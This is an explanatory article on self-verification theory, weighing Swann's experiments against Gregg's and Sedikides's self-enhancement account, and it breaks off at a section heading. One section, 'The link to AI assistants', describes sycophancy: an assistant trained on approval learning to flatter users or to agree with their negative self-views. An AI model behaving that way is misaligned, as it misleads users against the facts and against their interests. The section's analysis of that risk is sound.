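# Self-verification: why people may prefer to have a negative self-view confirmed, and what this predicts for AI assistants trained on approval

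## Self-views, feedback and how a preference for criticism is measured

Self-verification theory, a theory in social psychology, holds that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if they think badly of themselves. William Swann, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin, has developed it since 1981. Its main rival is the older and more familiar view that nearly everyone wants praise.

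Suppose a student firmly believes that she is dull. Two strangers have each read a questionnaire she filled in and written a short evaluation of her. One found her interesting and the other found her dull, and she must choose which of them to spend the next hour with. She would pick the first if she only wanted a good opinion, but if Swann is right, she may well pick the second, because that person seems to have understood her. In one real experiment of this kind, participants talked into a tape recorder while they decided. Ashokkumar and Swann, in *The Saboteur Within*, quote a participant who thought the favourable evaluation "sounds good" but felt that the unfavourable evaluator "seems to know more about me".

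### Self-views and the two motives

A self-view is a person's belief about themselves, either specific ("I am bad at sport") or global ("I am worthless"). Self-esteem is a person's overall evaluation of their own worth. *The Self*, an introductory textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, describes self-esteem as partly a stable trait and partly a state that shifts from day to day and even hour to hour. The feedback experiments are mostly about the trait.

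People with low self-esteem can still think well of some of their attributes. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, asked 486 undergraduates to compare themselves with other students on intellect, sport, looks, art and music, and social skill, using a scale from 1 (the bottom 5%) to 10 (the top 5%). The students also filled in the Rosenberg scale, a widely used questionnaire about self-worth. Of those with very low self-esteem, 80% credited themselves with at least one good attribute, and 65% of those with very high self-esteem admitted to at least one bad one. So an experimenter testing whether people like to have their self-views confirmed has to measure how they see the specific attribute the feedback is about. Telling someone with low self-esteem that he is bad at tennis may not confirm his self-view, since he may think he is good at it.

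Self-enhancement is the motive to see oneself, and be seen, favourably. Self-verification is the motive to have others confirm one's firmly held self-views, whether positive or negative. If a man thinks he is witty, a friend who calls him witty satisfies both motives. The motives conflict only when the self-view is negative, so testing one theory against the other requires people with negative self-views. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, estimate that about 70% of an ordinary sample have positive self-views. A study that finds a general liking for praise without measuring participants' self-views is therefore consistent with either theory.

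The idea behind self-verification is older than the name. Prescott Lecky, an American psychologist whose book on the subject was published in 1945, after his death, held that people try to keep their beliefs about themselves consistent. Swann, in *Identity Negotiation*, credits him with the idea that people want others to see them as they see themselves. Swann came to the idea himself as a graduate student, while working with Mark Snyder on self-fulfilling expectations. They would, for instance, lead one person to believe that a stranger was hostile, and the stranger would then become aggressive in response to how that person treated them. But Swann (2005), in *The self and identity negotiation*, recalls noticing that some of the people he had labelled in this way had their own views of who they were, resisted the label and tried to change the other person's mind.

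In 1981 Swann and Stephen Read published six experiments on how people seek, attend to and remember feedback that fits their self-views. They reasoned that people use their self-views to predict how others will treat them and to decide how to act, so giving up even an unflattering one makes both harder. This applies mainly to self-views a person is sure of, which is why the definition includes the words "firmly held".

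### Choices, ratings and reading times

In these experiments, "feedback" means an evaluation of the participant, which the experimenter has usually made up. When a person asks for or chooses criticism of themselves over praise, psychologists call it negative feedback seeking. Kwang and Swann sort studies of feedback seeking into four kinds by how they measure preference. Participants either choose which evaluator to meet, rate how much they would like to meet each one, choose which written evaluation to read, or rate how much they would like to read each one.

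Many experimenters also ask participants how accurate the feedback is and how it makes them feel. The two answers can be very different. The student who thinks she is dull may enjoy reading that she is interesting but not believe it.

Some measures infer preference from behavior instead of asking about it. In one of the 1981 experiments, Swann and Read told people that a stranger had formed a good or a bad impression of them, then timed how long they spent reading the stranger's remarks, which were vague enough to fit anybody. People who saw themselves as likable read longer when they expected compliments, and people who saw themselves as dislikable read longer when they expected criticism. Reading time is harder to fake than a stated preference but also harder to interpret, since people linger over things that worry them as well as things they want.

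Whether people seem to prefer praise or criticism depends on the choices the experimenter offers as well as on the people themselves. In 1989 Swann and colleagues told women students that a computer was analysing their personalities and would answer some questions about them. Each woman ranked five of her attributes by how much she wanted to hear about each. Then, for every attribute, she picked two questions from a set of six, three about strengths and three about faults. Twenty of the women had rated themselves clearly high on one attribute and clearly low on another. Ten of them ranked their best attribute first and only one ranked her worst first, which looks like self-enhancement. Yet when the same women, in the same session, had to pick questions about their worst attribute, they chose on average 1.25 about faults and 0.75 about strengths, which looks like self-verification.

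The preference for hearing about faults also depended on who was included. When the analysis covered all 42 participants, 29% of whom saw even their worst attribute as more good than bad, the women chose the two kinds of question about that attribute equally often.

### A weaker taste for praise and a preference for criticism

Suppose an experimenter asks two groups of equal size to rate, out of 10, how much they want praise and how much they want criticism.

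| | Praise | Criticism | Praise minus criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with positive self-views | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| People with negative self-views | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Average of the two groups | 6.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

The bottom right-hand figure, 3.5, is the main effect of praise, meaning how much more people want praise than criticism, averaged over everyone. Researchers read it as the size of self-enhancement. The interaction is the difference between the two groups in how much they favour praise, here 6 minus 1, or 5. Researchers read it as the size of self-verification, because it measures how much the feedback people prefer depends on what they already believe about themselves.

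In this example self-verification is "larger" than self-enhancement, 5 against 3.5. And people with negative self-views still prefer praise, by 5 to 4.

With two groups, the preference for praise over criticism among people with negative self-views equals the main effect minus half the interaction, here 3.5 − 2.5 = 1. They prefer criticism only if the interaction is more than twice the main effect. If their two ratings were swapped, so that they gave praise 4 and criticism 5, the main effect would fall to 2.5 and the interaction would rise to 7. Their preference would then be 2.5 − 3.5 = −1, so they would prefer criticism. An interaction alone shows that people with negative self-views have a weaker preference for praise over criticism than other people do, but it does not show that they prefer criticism.

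An interaction also doesn't show where the difference comes from. If people with negative self-views had rated praise 8 and criticism 7, the main effect and the interaction would be the same as in the table. But these people would like praise as much as others do and mind criticism less.

Kwang and Swann acknowledge that the interaction is the more lenient test, and that the most straightforward support for the theory would be a full reversal, with people who have negative self-views preferring criticism to praise. They defend the lenient test because self-verification is about the match between the feedback and the self-view, and criticism can also fail to match. Someone who thinks he is slightly below average at his job gets no confirmation from a boss who calls him hopeless. That is a fair point about the theory, but under the lenient test, a result reported as evidence of self-verification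 may come from a study in which both groups preferred praise. The only way to find out is to look at the ratings of the people with negative self-views.

### One experiment measured two ways

The gap between measures also appears in real data. Giesler, Josephs and Swann (1996), in *Self-Verification in Clinical Depression*, told each participant that two graduate students had begun to write personality profiles from the participant's questionnaire answers. The experimenter said that a scheduling mistake had left time to read only one of the full profiles, but that the participant could see a short summary of each before choosing. Everyone got the same two summaries. One described a well-adjusted, happy and self-confident person, and the other described someone unhappy, unconfident and uncomfortable around others. Participants announced their choice aloud, then rated on 11-point scales how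 much they wanted to read each profile and how accurate and favourable each summary was.

The study also included a group of clinically depressed people, but comparing the other two groups is enough to show the problem. Of the 20 participants with high self-esteem, 25% chose the negative profile, compared with 64% of the 25 with low self-esteem. The 64% is weak evidence of a preference for criticism, because the people with low self-esteem rated their desire to read the negative profile at 8.64 and the positive one at 8.24, a difference far too small to distinguish from none. The percentage also represents only 16 people out of 25, and a fair coin gives 16 or more heads in 25 throws about one time in nine.

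They were keen to read both the praise and the criticism. A forced choice records a slight preference in the same way as a strong one, and it doesn't show how much the person also wanted the other option. Ratings don't require people to give anything up, so someone can rate both highly without ever deciding between them. Kwang and Swann found the same difference between choices and ratings when they pooled the studies of feedback seeking. Choices leaned towards self-verification, while ratings of written feedback leaned towards self-enhancement.

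A second difficulty is that the "low self-esteem" group had low self-esteem only compared with most other students. Giesler and colleagues recruited it from the bottom 30% of scores on the Rosenberg scale, but its average score was 20.4 on a scale from 0 to 40, close to the midpoint. The group also rated the two summaries about equally accurate, at 6.60 for the positive and 6.48 for the negative. Swann's theory gives no reason to expect such a group to prefer criticism, and its ratings showed no such preference.

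The individual answers are more informative than the averages because they show that people's beliefs about themselves largely predicted which profile they asked to read. Eleven of the people with low self-esteem thought the negative summary was more accurate, and all eleven chose the negative profile. Another eleven thought the positive summary was more accurate, and eight of them chose the positive profile.

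Aiden Gregg, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, argues in *Is Identity Per Se Irrelevant?* (2009) that choosing criticism does not show that a person wants it. Choosing is a behaviour and wanting is a motive, and people regularly do things they do not want to do. A patient who expects bad news may still open the letter with his test results because he wants to know what is in it, though he does not want to be ill. In the same way, the student who thinks she is dull may pass over the admiring stranger because she thinks he is mistaken about her, which makes an hour with him seem pointless. Gregg therefore also asked people how much they wanted the feedback to be true, a question that the standard experiments leave out. In his two questionnaire studies, people who thought less of themselves found criticism more believable but did not want it to be true any more than others did,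 though the feedback they were judging was hypothetical.

### The link to AI assistants

The same question arises for AI assistants trained on approval, which means trained to produce responses that people, or models standing in for people, rate highly. Much of this training relies on preference data, which are records of which of several responses a person chose. One known hazard is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or please the user when the facts or the user's interests call for something else. Flattery is the obvious form, but if a user who calls himself a failure prefers the answer that agrees with him, training on his choices could teach a model to agree. Each record is also a forced choice between texts, much like the choice between the two personality profiles. It shows which answer the user picked, but not how much he liked the other one or whether he wanted the one he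 picked to be true.

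## The case that people want their self-view confirmed even when it is negative

Swann's explanation of why someone would choose a critic starts with the purpose of self-views. Ashokkumar and Swann trace self-views to childhood, when children notice how other people treat them and infer what they are like and roughly where they stand. A child whose family mistreats her may conclude that she stands at the bottom. This explains how she came to think badly of herself, but not yet why, twenty years later, she would prefer the company of someone who agrees.

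### Two reasons to want confirmation

Swann offers an epistemic reason, which concerns knowledge, and a pragmatic reason, which concerns dealings with other people.

The epistemic reason is that a stable self-view makes the world predictable. Swann and colleagues compare it to the rudder of a ship. If a woman has believed for years that she is dull, the belief helps her guess how a party will go and which invitations to accept. If someone finds her fascinating, she has reason to doubt the belief and, more alarmingly, her ability to judge herself. Ashokkumar and Swann illustrate the danger with William Thompson, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, whose drinking had destroyed so much of his memory that he forgot who he was. He no longer knew how to behave towards people and couldn't sustain relationships. But Thompson had lost his whole sense of himself, and someone who goes from believing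 "I am dull" to believing "I am quite good company" loses much less.

There is better evidence that unexpected praise unsettles people. In a 2013 experiment that Ashokkumar and Swann describe, Ayduk and colleagues measured participants' blood pressure and observed their facial expressions and posture as they received feedback. People with negative self-views reacted to praise as if to a threat, and to criticism with the kind of arousal associated with approaching something. People with positive self-views showed the opposite. If people with negative self-views merely liked praise less than others do, it should have left them indifferent rather than alarmed. Their arousal at criticism is harder to interpret, since people also approach someone they mean to argue with.

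The pragmatic reason is that dealings with others run more smoothly when they see you accurately. People who think too little of you may patronise you, and people who think too much of you may expect too much. Suppose a man who is bad with figures has a manager who thinks he is a gifted accountant. She will soon put him in charge of the department's budget, and he would have been better off if she had known. But if he only believes he is bad with figures, her good opinion does him no harm beyond some worry, and it might get him a better job. Swann argues in *The Trouble with Change* that people seek confirmation of their self-views whether or not those views are well founded. When they are unfounded, the pragmatic reason rests on the problems the person expects.

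The pragmatic reason also applies only if the person will have to deal with the evaluator. The women in the 1989 experiment, who picked questions for a computer to answer about them, had no relationship with the computer to protect. If they wanted it to confirm their faults, their reason must have been epistemic.

How certain people are of their self-views helps to distinguish self-verification from a wish for self-improvement. People plan around the self-views they are sure of, so those seeking self-verification should try hardest to confirm these views. A student who asks about her faults in order to correct them, or to settle a doubt, should instead ask most about the attributes she is least sure of. Swann and colleagues cite several studies in which people worked harder to confirm the self-views they were more certain of.

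### How people secure confirmation

The simplest way for people to have their self-view confirmed is to spend time with others who already share it, which is why so many of the experiments offer a choice of evaluators. People also signal who they are through their clothes, posture or the way they introduce themselves, so that strangers start out with roughly the right idea. If a stranger still gets the wrong idea, people try to correct it.

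In one of their 1981 experiments, Swann and Read studied people who suspected that someone found them more or less likable than they found themselves. According to Swann's summary, these people tried to bring the other person's opinion into line with their own, even when that meant being liked less. This is stronger evidence than a choice between two written evaluations, because keeping a good impression took no effort, so even someone with only a weak taste for praise would have let it stand.

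In 1982 Swann and Hill gave people feedback that contradicted their self-views and let only some of them respond. Those who could respond disputed the feedback and afterwards rated themselves much as before, while those who couldn't respond changed their self-ratings. So arguing with a compliment may keep a person from believing it.

When people can't change what others think of them, they can still perceive it selectively. In the reading-time experiment, they spent longer on remarks that they expected to fit their self-views. Another of the 1981 experiments found a similar bias in memory. People with positive self-views remembered more of the favourable statements about themselves, and people with negative self-views remembered more of the unfavourable ones. Like reading time, memory is a poor guide to what people want, since an insult can be memorable simply because it hurt. But these biases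 help explain how a negative self-view can survive in friendly company, because the person leaves thinking that others agree with her more than they do. She can also dismiss an admirer as a poor judge of character. Swann cites a 1975 study by Shrauger and Lund in which people had more confidence in the perceptiveness of evaluators who agreed with them.

Swann and colleagues report that participants in another of the 1981 experiments spent their own money on feedback that confirmed their self-views, which is a better sign that they wanted it.

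### Praise for strengths and criticism for weaknesses

If self-verification applies to particular self-views, a person with low self-esteem should still welcome praise for the things she thinks she is good at. The 1989 experiments support this. In the computer experiment, even the women with low self-esteem wanted to hear about their best attribute more than their worst, though that analysis included only nine of them. Whether the women asked about strengths or faults depended on how they saw the attribute, and self-esteem made no detectable difference.

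In their third study, Swann and colleagues tested how people choose whom to spend time with. They brought together groups of four students who had never met, had them introduce themselves, and then gave each student three evaluations that supposedly came from the other three. One evaluator praised the student's best attribute, one criticised the worst attribute, and one praised the worst attribute. The first two evaluations exactly matched the student's own earlier ratings, while the third evaluator rated the worst attribute as highly as the student had rated the best one. Each student then compared the evaluators in pairs and indicated whom they would rather spend more time with. The analysis covered 26 students who each saw themselves as having one clearly good and one clearly bad attribute.

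| Pair of evaluators | Preferred by |
|---|---|
| Praised best attribute / criticised worst attribute | 22 / 4 |
| Praised best attribute / praised worst attribute | 22 / 4 |
| Criticised worst attribute / praised worst attribute | 16 / 10 |

Both evaluators gave equally high praise, but only one evaluator's praise matched what the student already believed, and 22 of the 26 students preferred that evaluator. A weaker taste for praise can't explain this, because both evaluators offered the same amount. But the compliments were about different attributes, and the students may have cared more about the things they were good at.

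Only the choice between the critic and the person who praised the student's worst attribute sets the two motives directly against each other. The students preferred the critic by a narrow margin, averaging 4.08 on a six-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5. If they had no real preference, a gap that large would turn up about 7 times in 100. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people prefer an accurate critic to a flatterer, and strong evidence that they would rather hear an accurate compliment than an accurate criticism. Swann and colleagues concede that self-verification theory does not address the preference for accurate compliments, and they conclude that people have both motives.

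Slightly negative self-views did not produce a preference for criticism. The researchers attribute this partly to certainty, since people tend to be surer of their more extreme self-views.

Swann and colleagues doubt that a person with low self-esteem could arrange her life so that others confirm only her strengths, because friends who think badly of one of a person's attributes tend to think badly of the person as a whole. Someone with many negative self-views may therefore have to choose between people who generally admire her and people who generally look down on her.

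### Explaining the choice aloud

Swann, Stein-Seroussi and Giesler (1992) had participants talk into a tape recorder while choosing which evaluator to meet. Participants with positive self-views tended to choose the favourable evaluator, and those with negative self-views tended to choose the unfavourable one. This reversal goes beyond a weaker taste for praise, but it was in people's choices, not in how much they wanted each meeting.

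Participants also gave their reasons in the recordings. Ashokkumar and Swann quote one person with a negative self-view who said that the unfavourable evaluator "better reflects my own view of myself". According to Knowledge (XXG), an online copy of Wikipedia, the reasons included an epistemic one, that the critic seemed likely to confirm their self-view, and a pragmatic one, that they would get on smoothly with the critic. Participants rarely mentioned self-improvement.

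People are often wrong about why they do things, and their explanations may just be what sounds sensible. Talking while deciding is less open to this problem than explaining the decision afterwards. But a speaker who says "better reflects my own view" could be commenting on the evaluator's insight, not showing that they wanted the view to be true. Gregg draws this distinction, and the rival account relies on it.

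Participants might also have chosen the critic to avoid an admirer they expected to disappoint. Another 1992 study let people take part in a different experiment instead of meeting either evaluator. Swann reports that they still preferred to meet the evaluator who confirmed their self-view. People who merely cared less about praise, but disliked criticism as much as anyone, should have chosen the other experiment, unless it sounded worse than meeting the critic.

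Swann rejects the idea that this is masochism. A masochist would enjoy the criticism, but the people on the tapes were torn. They liked the favourable evaluation and then talked themselves out of it.

### Liking praise at once and doubting it later

That sequence on the tapes led to an account of how the two motives fit together. A person only has to recognize praise to like it, and babies of about five months already look longer at smiling faces. To find out whether the praise confirms their self-view, the person must also recall that self-view and compare the two, which takes time and attention. So people with negative self-views should choose praise like everyone else when they are rushed or distracted.

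Swann, Hixon, Stein-Seroussi and Gilbert tested this in 1990. When they rushed people into choosing between two evaluators, participants picked the favourable one whatever their self-view. When they had time to think, people with negative self-views picked the unfavourable one. Making people rehearse a phone number while they chose had much the same effect as rushing them. According to Swann, once participants no longer had to rehearse the number, they switched to evaluators who confirmed their self-views.

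The change of mind suggests that people with negative self-views liked praise as much as other people did until they could compare it with what they believed about themselves. If they simply had a weaker taste for praise, they should have shown it while they were rehearsing the number too.

Hixon and Swann (1993), in *When Does Introspection Bear Fruit*, followed this up with four experiments. In one, 45 women with fairly low opinions of themselves rated themselves on the same five attributes as in 1989, some while remembering an eight-digit number. Each woman was also rated by a friend she had brought. The average correlation between a woman's ratings and her friend's was .71 for women with no number to remember and .43 for those with one. Women remembering a number rated their social skills slightly above their friends' ratings, while the others rated theirs below. This fits the idea that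 people need spare attention to consult their self-views and drift towards flattering answers without it.

In another of the experiments, women with positive or negative views of their own sociability had either 10 or 45 seconds to read two evaluations, and then rated the accuracy of each from −5 to +5. With 10 seconds, the women with negative self-views rated the favourable evaluation 2.18 and the unfavourable one −0.91. With 45 seconds, they rated them 2.25 and 1.17. The extra time made the unfavourable evaluation more believable to them but barely changed their rating of the favourable one. If they were comparing both evaluations with their self-views, their rating of the favourable one should have fallen.

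People's ratings also depend on what they think about. When the experimenter asked women with negative self-views to think about what kind of person they were, those with 45 seconds rated the unfavourable evaluation as more accurate, by 2.11 to 1.11, though this gap could easily be chance. When asked to think about why they were that kind of person, those with 45 seconds rated the favourable evaluation as more accurate, by 2.33 to −0.34. Hixon and Swann suspect that these women used the time to explain their faults away.

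In the last experiment, forty men who had scored in the bottom fifth on a questionnaire about social self-esteem read a favourable and an unfavourable evaluation, then rated out of 10 how much they wanted to meet each evaluator for a short chat.

| Time to decide | Favourable evaluator | Unfavourable evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 7.38 | 5.92 |
| 45 seconds | 6.46 | 6.31 |
| 3 minutes | 7.86 | 6.21 |

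After 45 seconds the preference for praise had disappeared, but no preference for criticism had replaced it. Hixon and Swann reply that the absolute level depends on details such as the attribute and the wording, and that their claim is about differences between conditions. This is a reasonable defence of the two-step account, which only requires thinking time to shift people away from praise, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that they end up wanting criticism. The unfavourable evaluator was also not very critical. He had given the men an average of 5 out of 10, which Hixon and Swann chose because it was close to how people with low scores on the questionnaire saw themselves.

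After three minutes the men preferred praise again. Hixon and Swann had predicted this because they thought people with enough time weigh the consequences, and a chat of 15 or 20 minutes with another student has hardly any. They expect the opposite when more is at stake, as in marriage. In a companion study with somewhat higher stakes, preferences for the unfavourable evaluator did grow with thinking time, but not reliably. This third step, weighing the consequences, makes the theory harder to test. Too little time to consult their self-views could explain why people prefer praise after 10 seconds, and seeing nothing at stake could explain the same preference after three minutes. Researchers therefore need to specify the stakes and the time required before they run the experiment.

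### Children with negative self-views

If the wish for confirmation depends on a settled self-view, it should be weaker in children, whose self-esteem is less stable than adults'. Ashokkumar and Swann date the preference to mid-childhood, citing 2003 work by Cassidy and colleagues. Third and seventh graders who thought badly of themselves in some area, such as sport, were more interested than other children in meeting a peer who had rated them badly in it. If anything, the pattern was stronger in the third graders, which doesn't fit well with the idea that it grows as self-views settle. The study also compared groups of children, so it doesn't show that any of them would rather meet the critic than an admirer.

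A later experiment with pre-adolescents went against the theory. The researchers gave children from the top and bottom fifths on a self-esteem questionnaire a favourable or unfavourable verdict that supposedly came from other children. Each child then had five minutes to look through individual remarks, some positive and some negative. Children with high self-esteem spent longer on the positive remarks whichever verdict they had received. Children with low self-esteem divided their time about equally after an unfavourable verdict, but after a favourable one they preferred the positive remarks as strongly as the children with high self-esteem did.

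Self-verification theory predicts that unexpected success should have threatened these children's self-views and sent them looking for criticism to restore them, but the success seems to have made them want more praise. The theory's defenders can answer that a ten-year-old's belief that she is worthless is not yet firm enough to need protecting. That may be right, but to test it, experimenters would have to measure how sure each child is of her self-view instead of inferring it from her age.

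## The case that people with a low opinion of themselves still want praise

Constantine Sedikides, a psychologist at the University of Southampton, would expect adults to behave like the children who wanted more praise after an unexpected success. He and Gregg think that people with a low opinion of themselves want praise like anyone else, but can't believe it.

Sedikides and Gregg (2003), in *Portraits of the Self*, call self-enhancement, the wish for a good opinion of oneself, "arguably the pre-eminent" motive people have concerning themselves. Sedikides, Skowronski and Gaertner (2004), in *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection Motivation*, rank it above the wish to confirm one's self-views. Sedikides and Gregg (2008), in *Self-Enhancement*, are more cautious. They leave readers to decide which motive comes first, and argue that people can flatter themselves only as far as the evidence allows.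 People tend to rate themselves above average on idealism, which is vague enough to allow a generous rating, but not on punctuality. They compare this wish to hunger, which persists even when there is no food in the house.

### Six experiments from 1993

The usual evidence that self-enhancement is stronger comes from *Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process* (Sedikides, 1993), in which people chose questions to ask themselves about whether they had a given trait. The traits were good or bad, and either central or peripheral to how people saw themselves. The questions also varied in how much they would reveal. For instance, asking yourself whether you would return a lost wallet tells you more about your honesty than asking whether you admire honest people.

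Sedikides's participants asked more revealing questions about their good central traits than about their bad ones, and they were readier to conclude that they had the good ones. If they had mainly wanted confirmation, they should have asked revealing questions about both, because people are surest of their central traits. Sedikides ranked self-enhancement first among the motives and self-verification second.

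Kwang and Swann object that five of the six experiments did not measure participants' existing self-views, although Sedikides had written that a proper test would need this. Without that measure, either motive could explain a preference for questions about one's virtues. The sixth experiment did, and its correlations were .50 for self-enhancement and .46 for self-verification. Correlations are standardised, so the factor of two in the earlier worked example does not apply. If the groups with positive and negative self-views were about equal in size, effects this close mean that people with negative self-views had little preference for either kind of answer.

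In *Quantifying self-motives*, Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides (2011) asked students to rate how much they liked to hear things that confirmed what they already thought of themselves and, in two of the three samples, how much they wanted to discover such things. Students with higher self-esteem wanted confirmation more, with correlations of .47, .51 and .22 in samples of 251, 102 and 195. This fits poorly with Swann's view, because a stable self-view should make life more predictable whether or not it is flattering. It suggests that people enjoy confirmation mostly when it is good news. But few of these students are likely to have thought very badly of themselves. Gregg and colleagues also acknowledge that the result conflicts with experiments in which people with negative self-views chose their critics about as often as other people chose their admirers.

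### Why an ugly duckling might visit its critic

Gregg accepts that people with negative self-views tend to choose critics, and that Swann and colleagues have made some alternative explanations unlikely, such as a search for tips on self-improvement. But he calls the evidence that these people want to confirm their negative self-views weak and circumstantial, because he thinks ordinary reasoning leads to the same choices.

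He says that concluding people want criticism because they choose a critic is like the mistake psychoanalysts made when they saw that people sometimes destroy themselves and inferred a death instinct. Later research suggested that people who act against their own interests usually want something else, such as quick relief from feeling bad.

He then points out that people are not free to believe whatever they like. Just as a sense of duty can make someone give up an evening to paperwork, reason makes people accept conclusions they would rather avoid. He calls this "raison oblige theory", after *noblesse oblige*, and illustrates it with a duckling that is sure it is ugly but longs to be a swan. One neighbour thinks it beautiful and another thinks it ugly. If the duckling wants to learn about its looks, it has no reason to consult the admirer, who is wrong as far as it can tell. The critic is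 at least right on the one point the duckling can check, so it goes to the critic while wishing that the admirer were right.

This explains much of Swann's evidence without assuming an extra motive. In the experiment with the two personality profiles, and in another study by Swann's group, choices depended on how accurate people thought the feedback was, not on how much they would have liked it. People in a hurry favour praise because they can still tell a kind remark from an unkind one but have no time to judge which is true. Gregg is also suspicious of how researchers coded the tapes of people thinking aloud. One category was the comfort of having one's self-view confirmed, and possibly only one rater came up with it independently. Of the three comments published to illustrate it, only one mentions feeling at ease.

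But the duckling already believes that it is ugly, and its reasoning doesn't explain why it would go to hear this again. Gregg himself says that feedback must be believable to be worth hearing, but that being believable isn't enough. Swann can answer that hearing a familiar judgment again is reassuring.

Markant (2025), in *Self-verification and the perceived reliability of uncertain feedback sources*, offers an answer that doesn't assume people want confirmation. In his model, feedback is evidence both about whether you have a trait and about whether the source is a good judge of you. A reliable source always gets the trait right, and an unreliable one answers at random. Suppose the student who thinks she is dull is 90% sure of it, and gives a stranger a 50% chance of being reliable. She expects a reliable stranger to call her dull 90% of the time and an unreliable one to do so 50% of the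 time. If he calls her dull, the probability that he is reliable rises to 90/(90 + 50), or 64%. If he calls her interesting, it falls to 10/(10 + 50), or 17%.

| How sure she is that she is dull | Chance he is reliable, if he calls her dull | Chance he is reliable, if he calls her interesting |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 64% | 17% |
| 60% | 55% | 44% |

So she has a good reason to spend the hour with the critic, because he has passed a test that the admirer failed and may be able to tell her something she doesn't know about herself. The model also predicts that people will most strongly favour sources that agree with them on the self-views they are surest of. Swann had taken this pattern as a mark of self-verification.

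Markant tested this on 156 people, who answered interview questions and then read four predictions about their personality that he told them came from an AI model. He had rigged the predictions to agree or disagree with their self-ratings. People rated the model as more reliable when it agreed with them and less reliable when it disagreed, and both effects were larger for central traits. They were also more interested in seeing further predictions after agreement. But most of them thought well of themselves, so agreement was usually a compliment too. He says a study of negative self-views is needed to separate the effect of agreement from that of praise.

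### Praise from an expert

If people with a low opinion of themselves turn down praise because they find it hard to believe, they should welcome it from somebody they trust. If they want their self-view confirmed, they should like praise from that person less than praise from others, because it is harder to dismiss.

*Says Who?* (Szumowska, Wójcik, Szwed and colleagues, 2022) reports two preregistered experiments with 342 adults. According to Science in Poland's *Me, myself and I*, the researchers selected people who were clearly confident or clearly unconfident about their social skills, gave them further tests, and told them that two diagnoses were ready, one that agreed with their self-view and one that contradicted it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research in Psychological Science*, people preferred the diagnosis that agreed with their self-view when the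 contradicting one came from a student. When the contradicting one came from an experienced psychologist, that preference disappeared in one experiment and reversed in the other.

This is the best evidence so far that credibility drives many of the choices Swann attributes to a self-verification motive, but it is not evidence that people want praise. The overall result combines confident and unconfident participants, and for the confident ones, the psychologist's diagnosis was the unfavorable one. Their interest in it seems to reflect trust in an expert more than a desire for praise.

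Swann's side can reply that accuracy was always part of the theory. Ayduk and colleagues describe self-verification as a desire for "subjective accuracy and consistency" in one's self-views, so someone who prefers feedback she finds believable is doing what the theory predicts. But this leaves little difference between Swann's theory and Gregg's unless people also want consistency for its own sake. One finding about married couples suggests that they do, since how perceptive people thought their spouses were did not predict their commitment to the marriage. Gregg answers that the question was about the spouse's perceptiveness in general, not about how well the spouse understood them.

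There have been few other critical tests since 2015. In the 2025 preprint *Robust preferences for information that violates one's self-perception*, 266 students took part in five studies. In some of these, students filled in questionnaires about their traits, received invented scores, and could then give up part of a bonus to retake a questionnaire or avoid it. They paid to retake questionnaires whose scores had contradicted their self-ratings, especially when the score was less flattering, and paid to avoid those whose scores had agreed. This is weaker evidence against Swann than it appears, because people who think a score is wrong may retake the questionnaire to correct it, as his theory predicts.

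The researchers therefore gave 50 other students a choice between seeing their own earlier self-rating again and seeing a score from a supposedly validated algorithm. All but one chose the algorithm most of the time. But rereading your own self-rating doesn't confirm it, because nobody else has agreed with it. The researchers also studied healthy undergraduates and did not select them for negative self-views. The preprint shows that people can be curious about themselves, but it is weak evidence about what someone with a firmly negative self-view wants to hear.

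### Fear of disappointing an admirer

Someone may also avoid an admirer because she expects to let him down. She would love to be as interesting as he thinks but doubts that she could keep it up. Gregg and colleagues similarly suggest that people with negative self-views pass up chances to feel better about themselves because they doubt that they can achieve the change. Sedikides and Gregg add that people with low self-esteem put protecting the esteem they have ahead of gaining more.

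Swann accepts much of this. Kwang and Swann say that people avoid evaluators who think too highly of them because such evaluators may become disappointed and leave, and this fear fits within the pragmatic reason for self-verification. The disagreement is about whether people with a negative self-view still prefer to have it confirmed when there is nobody to disappoint. The experiments with written profiles and with the computer slightly support Swann's view, though the groups were small and the preferences weak.

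Two studies from the 1980s tried to control statistically for people's expectations. Kwang and Swann left these studies out of their final analysis because self-views presumably work by shaping expectations, so controlling for expectations also removes much of the effect of self-views. That objection is fair, but fear of failure might still explain the choices. A better experiment, which nobody in this dispute seems to have run, would tell some participants that the admirer will watch them perform and others that he never will, and then test whether people with negative self-views prefer the critic even in the second group.

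### Believing a criticism without wanting it to be true

People can believe something bad about themselves and still hate that it is true. To separate belief from preference, Gregg asked 179 people, mostly female students, to imagine hearing four highly flattering and four highly critical statements about their personality. He reasoned that if Swann is right, people with lower self-esteem should mind the criticism less and want it to be true more than others do. They found the criticism more plausible, with a correlation of about .4, but they wanted it to be true slightly less than others did. People expected criticism to hurt and praise to please them regardless of their self-esteem.

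In his second study, 141 high school students and parents imagined that someone called Chris had written down an opinion of their looks or intelligence. Their self-view again predicted how accurate they thought Chris was, but not whether they wanted him to be right or wanted to see him again. However, only a quarter saw themselves as unattractive, and fewer saw themselves as unintelligent. If half the participants answered about looks, about 18 of them thought themselves unattractive, and only about nine of those would have read a criticism. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real wish for confirmation.

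The question also has a problem, because people can want others to know their faults without being glad to have them. Someone with a terrible memory may wish it were better and still want her colleagues to know about it. Wanting to see Chris again is closer to what Swann has in mind, so the null result on that measure is evidence against him, though limited because the group was so small. The result also fits Gregg's theory slightly badly, since his theory gives people with negative self-views a reason to seek out a critical Chris. He can reply that he asked what they wanted, not what they would choose.

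If confirmation is reassuring, criticism should upset people less when it matches their self-view. Gregg cites a 1987 study by Swann and three colleagues in which criticism left people with negative self-views as depressed, anxious and hostile as everyone else, although they liked the critic more than other people did. The blood-pressure experiment by Ayduk and colleagues, published after Gregg's paper, did find the difference he had said was missing. Gregg had suggested that praise might distress people with negative self-views because it is painful to hear something you would love to believe and can't. That could explain their alarm at praise in the later experiment, but not their reaction to criticism.

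## When people with low self-esteem accept praise: certainty, importance and the pooled evidence

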